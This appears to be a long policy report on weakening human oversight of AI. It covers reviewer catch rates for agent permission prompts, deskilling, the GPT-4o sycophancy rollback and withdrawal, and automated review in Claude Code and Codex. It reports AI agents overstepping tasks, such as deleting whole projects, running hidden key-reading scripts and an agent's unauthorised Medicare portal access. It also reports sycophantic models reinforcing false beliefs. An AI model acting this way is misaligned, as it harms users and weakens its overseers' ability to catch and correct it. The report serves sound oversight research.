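Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose reviewers catch half of the obvious errors and a tenth of the subtle ones. If 80% of the seeded errors are obvious but only 20% of the real ones are obvious, the test will measure a catch rate of 42% when the true rate is 18%. The organisation should report results for obvious and subtle errors separately, and compare both with the real errors later found in requests that reviewers approved.

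### What might raise the catch rate

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 commercial agent systems, 15 of which asked users to approve actions as they arose. They concluded that no existing kind of safeguard gave strong protection with little burden on the user. They rated approval at each step as strong but tiring. Anthropic's experiment suggests that it can also be weak, because it depends on users paying attention, and repeated requests wear that attention down.

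Reducing the number of approval requests did not improve oversight in Yan's experiment. Some participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow an action, forbid it or have the agent ask. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but these participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve every action.

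Rules that ran actions automatically caused little of the difference between the groups. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up for approval. People who reviewed every action individually approved only 40% of the overreaching ones. Yan does not establish why. Setting rules may have made participants feel protected. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment.

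More precise rules may work better. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users approve a limited scope, such as searching one folder, and asks again only when the agent goes outside it. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system allowed 98.3% of harmless actions without asking and flagged 99.4% of actions that exceeded the user's permission. Of the 16 people in the user study, 15 preferred it to the ordinary method. But a flag often still leaves the decision to the user, and people's preference for a system doesn't show that they make better decisions with it.

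Another way to reduce the number of requests is to require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API. At that rate, the 20 reviewers would have 16 requests a day to examine instead of 2,000, and could spend several minutes on each. Claude made the estimate with limited information about what the actions did, so the organisation would need its own list of irreversible actions. Many other harmful actions can be reversed only if somebody notices them in time.

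Asking people to approve plans instead of individual steps uses their judgement where it seems strongest, but it doesn't stop an agent from departing from a good plan. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 50 of them, the agent understood the task but went beyond it, for instance by deleting a whole project when asked to delete only the files it had created. Plan approval therefore works best with an automatic check that stops the agent when it leaves the plan. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. This is again evidence about preference, though a mistake found halfway through is usually easier to repair.

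A clearer display could help with errors that even a careful reader would miss. Reviewers' failures contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, but a permission request usually shows a command and not what it will do. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary-looking command to build a program also runs a hidden script that reads the user's private login key. Their system holds an agent's file changes in a separate area and shows them to the user before they become permanent. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents using the system noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

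These results show that a system can keep damage reversible, but not that a tired user would notice the three remaining problems. Holding back changes also cannot recover a password that an agent has already sent to someone. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support for showing users the effects of an action. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, though they may simply have been more careful people. Salerno and colleagues recommend that each request state whether the action can be undone, which would be easy to add and easy to test with seeded errors.

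Rotation has the least direct evidence. Short breaks restored attention in laboratory studies of monitoring, and the fall from 17% to 5% suggests fresh reviewers do better. But even if rotation kept every reviewer as alert as Anthropic's testers were at the start, 83% of the dangerous commands would still get through. A new reviewer also doesn't know what the agent has been doing, and may need to read through the session before judging a request. Rotation is worth trying where the test shows a steep decline from a good starting level.

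### What Article 14 assumes about people

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. For some uses of biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to measure how many they do catch.

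The oversight duty was to apply from August 2026, the date Li and colleagues still gave in May. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Most coding assistants probably fall outside the high-risk category, so the experiments on them are only indirect evidence about the hospital, hiring and benefits systems that the article is mainly about. Providers of those systems now have time to run their own tests.

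Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such policies depend on an ability people mostly lack. Green reviewed research on how people use algorithms and concluded that, in the vast majority of it, people could not reliably protect against errors, bias and inflexibility. Anthropic's result fits that conclusion. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of errors would together catch only about 25%, even if their mistakes were unrelated.

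Yan's participants did much better, so the ability seems to depend partly on how many requests people receive and how clearly the requests describe what will happen. Article 14 leaves room for good design, but a provider could give a reviewer training, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the reviewer could still approve nearly everything.

Green's second objection is that such rules create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm. If a benefits office's reviewer catches 5% of wrongful refusals, the office can still say that a person approved every decision. The people it wrongly refuses may then blame the reviewer instead of those who built and bought the system. If the office had to publish the reviewer's catch rate, claimants and courts could see how little protection the approval gave.

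## How to check that people could still do the work without the system

A reviewer who rejects a bad decision often has to make a better one, and when an AI system fails completely, people have to do all of its work. Both require skills that staff rarely use while the system is running. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost much of the skill needed to take over. Operators also tend to have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

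She also noticed that the people supervising the automated plants of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. A company can therefore supervise a system well for years by relying on skills that its newer staff are not learning.

An organisation can lose the ability to do the work if its experts get out of practice, its newcomers never learn, or it stops employing enough people who know how. Regular practice helps the experts, but newcomers need teaching first, and neither practice nor teaching helps if the skilled people have left.

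### Experts out of practice

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

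The fall remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed almost twice as many colonoscopies. Busier doctors may have examined each patient faster, and the researchers had no data on how long examinations took. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, and those centres may have had an unusually good few months beforehand.

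The results with AI switched on are another reason for doubt. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. In Poland, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no more than before they had it. This suggests that something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload, though doctors becoming less careful in general could also explain it.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI's help. If so, the problem was more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and the doctors might recover quickly.

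The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study in which detection without AI did not fall. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same. These results call for caution because the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

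Because the two observational studies conflict, a hospital cannot use them to predict how well its own doctors will work without AI after they have used it. It can measure any change by recording detection rates before it introduces the AI and again afterwards, in examinations done without AI and with comparable patients and workload. To detect a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, it would need about 820 such examinations in each period, so it can judge a department this way but not a single doctor.

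### Newcomers who never learn

The evidence on beginners comes from a randomized experiment, which is a stronger kind of study. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic project, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half were randomly assigned to work with a chat assistant that could write complete answers. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

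The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, but it is about 15% of the total. They were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished, while 4 of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The score gap was largest in debugging (finding and explaining errors), one of the skills people most need to oversee AI-written code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone.

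Some ways of using the assistant preserved much more learning than others.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
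| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. This is weak evidence that asking about concepts is worth the extra time, because the groups were tiny and people chose their own methods, so the more curious or capable programmers may have chosen to ask questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning further, because agents demand less thought from the user than a chat assistant does, but the two researchers did not test this.

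*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse once the AI was removed. The first round measures each person's starting ability, but participants chose whether to ask for help, so this is weaker evidence than the coding trial.

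An employer cannot tell from AI-assisted work whether a trainee is learning. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI although one uses it to practise more and the other to avoid practising. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and linked them to competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Its results are consistent with the supervised qualifying rounds admitting programmers who use AI to practise more and excluding those who use it to avoid practising. Records of AI use cannot replace such a test because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the datasets with millions of observations of AI in use contain no measure of learning.

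An organisation can require newcomers to do some work unaided early on, encourage them to ask questions about anything the AI produces, and give them a supervised test without AI before letting them approve the system's decisions.

### Too few people, or too much work

Suppose an office has 40 people who can do its work by hand. Each year 15% of those remaining leave, and the office doesn't replace them because its AI system does more of the work each year. After seven years 13 are left, although the office never dismissed anyone or decided to give up its ability to work without the system. To keep that ability, it could hire trainees before it needs them, pay former staff to remain on call, or arrange for a similar office to help in an emergency.

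Even a skilled and stable staff can fall behind if AI produces more than they can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before the company adopts them. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

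The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

On these figures, there were 310 pull requests after the change for every 100 before it. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. This could happen without reviewers losing any skill or interest.

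The company's revert rate, the share of changes that undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught as many faults as people used to, in which case much of the lost human review was unnecessary. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change, so with fewer people reading the code, more faults could go unnoticed while the rate stays the same. He and colleagues acknowledge that the revert rate doesn't capture lasting defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. The company could find out more by having experts examine a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to monitor the code that people no longer read.

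### Four checks

**Scheduled work without AI** shows whether experts have kept their skills and helps maintain them. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Some operators may be glad to do this. She knew of a plant where they switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

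When mistakes can hurt people, practising without the AI on live cases is risky. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in about 3 fewer patients per 100 on days without it than on days with it. Recorded cases with known answers are safer. With either kind of case, the organisation should block access to the AI rather than just tell people not to use it. In two pilots for the coding trial, 35% and then about 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

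**A timed takeover drill** begins without warning while the system is mid-task. Staff must work out what it has already done and continue by hand, and the organisation records how long they take to make their first correct decision. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automated system hasn't had that time to prepare.

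The organisation should compare how long staff take in a drill with how long the work can safely wait. If staff need 20 minutes and harm begins after five, more practice is unlikely to close the gap, and the system needs a way to stop safely by itself. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Drills should also vary so that staff practise general ways of finding out what is wrong, since they cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen.

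**A count of the people able to run the fallback** should include only those who have recently passed a test without AI and whom the organisation could reach in an emergency. Job titles don't reliably show who can do the work. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that oversight rules should require a demonstrated ability to override a system, and this count would show how many people have that ability. The people counted also need working tools. For example, Pentagon staff who gave up Claude could go back to Excel.

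An organisation can check whether enough people can still do the work without the system by simulating an outage and measuring the backlog afterwards. It can also estimate the effect of a longer failure from how fast they work during a one-day test of the fallback.

### A five-day outage

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day. With the AI system, its 12 staff can each decide 100 claims a day, or 1,200 in total. Without it, they can each decide 25, or 300 in total, which is 30% of the normal volume. During a five-day outage, 3,500 claims pile up. Once the system returns, the office can clear 200 old claims a day on top of the new ones, so it needs 17.5 working days to catch up.

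| | Share handled without AI | Backlog after five days | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12 staff, all able to work unaided** | 30% | 3,500 | 17.5 |
| **12 staff, 8 able to work unaided** | 20% | 4,000 | 20 |
| **12 staff, claims up 15%** | 26% | 4,250 | 85 |
| **10 staff, all able to work unaided** | 25% | 3,750 | Never, without extra help |

An office with little spare capacity recovers slowly or not at all after a failure, even if everyone has kept their skills. For example, an office whose 10 staff can handle exactly 1,000 claims a day using AI looks efficient until something goes wrong.

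Spare capacity also gives staff time to practice working without AI. If each of the 12 staff does this for one day a month, the office handles 900 fewer claims. It has room for about 4,200 extra claims in a month of 21 working days, so it would still keep up easily. With 10 staff, the same practice would put the office 750 claims further behind every month, and a manager would probably cancel it.

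If a fifth of claims are urgent, the 12 staff can decide all the urgent ones during the outage and still decide 100 others each day. But they must be able to pick out the urgent claims without the AI, so a drill should include sorting claims as well as deciding them.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills are not worth practising. Few offices would want their accountants to give up calculators to stay good at arithmetic. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because AI or a web search can easily correct mistakes in syntax, the exact form that code must take. A doctor who becomes somewhat worse without AI may still find more growths overall if the AI is nearly always available. In an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection rose with AI whatever the doctor's skill (reported in Calafiore 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

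Overseeing work may also require different skills from doing it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Knowledge of the task seemed to matter more. Across all sessions, novices succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with intermediate knowledge or better. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must follow and notices when it gets a case wrong.

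Claude itself rated the users' expertise and success, and a session could succeed even if the user missed a dangerous fault. The accountant also presumably learned those rules by doing accounts. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they understand and remember little of it from classroom teaching alone. If AI does the accounts too, the next accountant may not know which cases to check.

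An organisation can use seeded errors to test whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they regularly practise doing the work unaided. It could give this practice to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, then compare the share of seeded errors each group catches after several months. If the practised group catches no more, the organisation needs to preserve the skill only in enough people to handle urgent work during an outage. If the practised group catches more, the organisation should budget for practice as part of the cost of oversight.

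## Why a model that users have grown used to is hard to change or withdraw

A developer may find a fault in its model and be able to correct it, but then discover that many users want the model left alone. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, which it brought to ChatGPT in May 2024, shows how much resistance from users can matter. OpenAI reversed a faulty update within days in April 2025, but when it removed the model that August, protests led it to bring the model back for another six months.

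### The flattering update of April 2025

Developers refine a language model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says these signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

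In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight given to user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores best once user ratings count for more than a third of the total. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to ratings would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would move 40% and train the model to flatter.

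OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the users' ratings instead. The tests missed the problem because none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy; OpenAI's account doesn't mention shortened testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the resulting behaviour clearly contradicted the company's own published specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

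OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough early usage and feedback to conclude that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up.

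The four steps of correction therefore took about five days together, compared with more than 22 months for New York City's chatbot. This is good evidence that OpenAI could correct a model quickly, though the conditions were favourable. The flattery was blatant, the previous version was ready to restore, and nobody had used the new one long enough to depend on it. A smaller increase in flattery could have passed the same tests and attracted few complaints.

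### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed older models from ChatGPT. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025), and thousands complained, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). On 8 August Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and by 12 August all paying users, but not free users, had it back by default.

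Some users missed GPT-4o's warmth, and others said GPT-5 gave worse answers. The second complaint was partly justified. In a post that Willison reproduced, Altman said the component that chooses a model for each question had broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some customers were cancelling their subscriptions, which also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to bring GPT-4o back.

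On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, that most use had shifted to GPT-5.2, and that newer models had better personalities and more ways to customise them. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

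The 0.1% figure may understate how many people were attached to GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers could choose a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If OpenAI counted all users and one in 20 paid, about 2% of paying subscribers were still choosing GPT-4o. In a user base of 500 million, even 0.1% is 500,000 people.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 190 days after its first attempt to do so. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and outside developers could still build it into their own software after that.

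The restoration of GPT-4o shows that withdrawing a familiar model can be difficult, but it does not show that OpenAI would have kept a dangerous one. OpenAI released GPT-5 as a new product, not to fix an urgent fault in GPT-4o, so it could bring GPT-4o back without reintroducing such a fault. But if OpenAI had discovered a serious but hard-to-see fault in GPT-4o that autumn, it would have had to remove the model against the wishes of users who had already persuaded it to reverse one withdrawal.

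### How pleasing behaviour spreads

AI models meet the three conditions for selection: versions differ in how much they please users, each update builds on earlier ones, and user ratings help decide which version the developer keeps. If users prefer answers that please them, and developers keep what users prefer, models will become more pleasing even if nobody intends to make them flatter users.

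A developer with millions of users can detect a preference too weak to matter to most of them, and act on it with every update. Suppose 52% of users prefer the more flattering of two versions of a model. In a test with 100 users, a majority would prefer that version about 62% of the time. With 10,000 users, a majority would prefer it almost every time.

The best evidence for such a preference comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

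Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality. Flattery also raised trust in the chatbot by 6–9% and willingness to use it again by 13% where the researchers compared these.

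These differences are modest. In the live conversations, quality ratings differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after a single session, and all the participants were in the United States. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as morally acceptable and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable. Many people would prefer approval to a chatbot instructed to condemn them, so the preference for flattery over balanced advice may be smaller than these results suggest. The researchers did not include a neutral condition, partly because people tended to interpret neutral answers as approval.

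People prefer flattery in experiments, even though ChatGPT's users had complained about it. The most likely explanation is that the participants often didn't notice the flattery. Many called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". If that explanation is right, users' ratings will discourage blatant flattery but reward flattery that users mistake for good judgement.

### What users of Claude rated highly

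*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks to users' judgement: that Claude would distort their beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner.

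Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations daily. In some of these, Claude told users they were right to suspect a conspiracy against them. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

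These figures measure the risk of harm rather than proven harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that a user had acted against their own values. The true rates could be higher, because people may regret a decision without telling the chatbot. Claude itself classified the conversations. When its ratings were checked against a human's, more than 95% were within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

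Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But conversations in which users had acted against their own values got a much smaller share than average, probably because many of those users had already expressed regret. Users can penalise only harm they have noticed, which excludes false beliefs they still hold.

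Developers often use a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer, instead of training on these ratings directly. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement. Selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed how often Claude did so. The raw ratings would suggest a worse result, but the preference model still did little to correct the problem.

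### When users are right to object

Users who object to losing a model may have good reasons. Someone who has spent a year learning to write with GPT-4o can no longer use much of that knowledge when the model disappears overnight, and someone who values its company loses that company. Altman later called the abrupt removal "a mistake", according to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI system is not necessarily harmful, and that their results may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

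User complaints are also a form of oversight. In April they helped expose a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and in August they forced the company to reconsider a badly planned change. But people mostly complain when they notice they have lost something. People misled by a flattering model may be its most satisfied users, so a lack of complaints, or a campaign to save the model, is weak evidence that it is harmless.

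A developer can sometimes fix a model's fault and still satisfy its users. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the answers in one experiment. Whether an answer endorsed people's behaviour affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on either. OpenAI could therefore keep GPT-4o's warmth in its successors while making them less ready to agree.

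### What a developer can do beforehand

The developer can announce an end date when it releases a model, or at least when it releases the replacement. When Altman restored GPT-4o, he said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it, which gave its supporters a reason to keep using it. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any removal, but users got 15 days. OpenAI had given three months' notice for GPT-5. A fixed date gives people time to adjust and less to campaign about. Organisations usually need longer, because they have to move software as well as change habits.

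Keeping the old version available alongside the new one for a set time makes the change easier and lets the developer go back if the new version is faulty. But it also prolongs any fault in the old version. If 500,000 people a day each have one conversation with the old version, and one conversation in 1,000 reinforces a harmful belief, a 90-day overlap adds 45,000 such conversations. The developer should therefore state in advance which kinds of fault would end the overlap early.

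Testers' objections need a defined weight against usage figures. After the April update, OpenAI promised to block launches based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. That is the right principle, but without a threshold, managers can still dismiss the objections as too vague each time.

Suppose ten testers record their verdicts separately, and three objections are enough to delay a launch. If each tester has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless update and a 40% chance of objecting to a harmful one, the rule delays 7% of harmless updates and 83% of harmful ones. During the delay, the developer can measure the behavior that the testers objected to. In April, for example, OpenAI could have given both versions of GPT-4o the same few hundred accounts of personal conflicts and counted how often each sided with a user who was clearly in the wrong.

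The developer can also ask users to rate the same advice again a week or a month later. OpenAI said after the April update that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Later ratings should reveal more of the advice that people regret taking, such as advice to send a particular message. Users are less likely to mark down advice that gave them a false belief they still hold, so the developer would still need its own tests for flattery.

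## How the three pressures add up, and whether replacing the human check is a loss

People correct a fault only if they notice it, understand it, decide to act and carry out the decision. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, people correct 41% of faults (0.8⁴). At 60% each, they correct 13%. The three pressures mainly weaken different steps, so together they can do a lot of damage even if each is moderate. The percentages in the table are invented.

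| Pressures at work | Notice | Understand | Decide | Carry out | Faults corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 41% |
| **Habituation** | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| **Habituation and release pressure** | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 17% |
| **All three** | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 13% |

The weakest step also limits the total. If reviewers notice only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the total cannot exceed 13.6% even if the other three steps work perfectly.

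### Where the multiplication misleads

The multiplication assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, but a fault that is easy to notice is often easy to understand too. Suppose every step succeeds for the half of faults that are obvious, and each step succeeds 60% of the time for the rest. The average at each step is still 80%, but people correct 56% of faults instead of 41%. An organisation that looked only at the average would not learn that people correct just 13% of the harder half.

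One weak step can also weaken another. If lock-in cuts the chance of carrying out a decision from 80% to 60%, the overall chance falls from 41% to 31%. Officials who cannot leave their supplier also have less reason to look for faults. If the chance of noticing a fault falls to 60% as well, the overall chance drops to 23%.

A fault that keeps recurring gives people several chances to notice it. If they have a 60% chance each time, they have a 94% chance of noticing it at least once in three occurrences. But if the other three steps each stay at 60%, the chance of correcting the fault rises only from 13% to 20%, and it can't exceed 22% however many times the fault recurs. Retrying all four steps helps more. Ten separate attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would correct the fault 75% of the time. But the attempts may all fail for the same reason, and no second attempt is possible if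 an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

The multiplication also leaves out time. An OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of it in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the government on 10 September, after another 10 to 40 days. A company needs some time to establish what happened before it reports an incident, but for those 84 days the officials responsible for the portal could not respond unless they had detected the access themselves. A contract can limit how long a supplier takes to tell its customer, but how quickly the supplier notices depends on who or what is watching its agents.

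### How Claude Code stopped asking

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users weakened this check before Anthropic did. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission, usually a very broad one, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many sessions also began with the checks bypassed.

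In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority of those using Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that lets the agent run almost any program it can write.

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It was at first an optional preview, and Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. On 14 August, it became the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026).

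At first, large business customers and those using Claude through other companies' clouds had to choose auto mode themselves. In late September, Anthropic made it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider. Organisations can still set a different default or turn auto mode off, and those that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team users, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

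OpenAI released a similar mode for Codex in April. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections, so it stopped to ask a person only 3 times. In May, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026).

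Both companies said that tired users were approving carelessly or switching the checks off. Neither cited a rival's product as a reason, though companies competing for customers have an incentive to interrupt them less. Habituation had made the prompts ineffective, and commercial pressure made them harder to keep. Dependence comes later, once customers have built their work around an agent that no longer asks for approval.

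### Is the automated check better?

Auto mode replaced a check that was barely working. In the experiment, it caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%. It also sets aside any standing permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, which restores a check for many users who had given up checking. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

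Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

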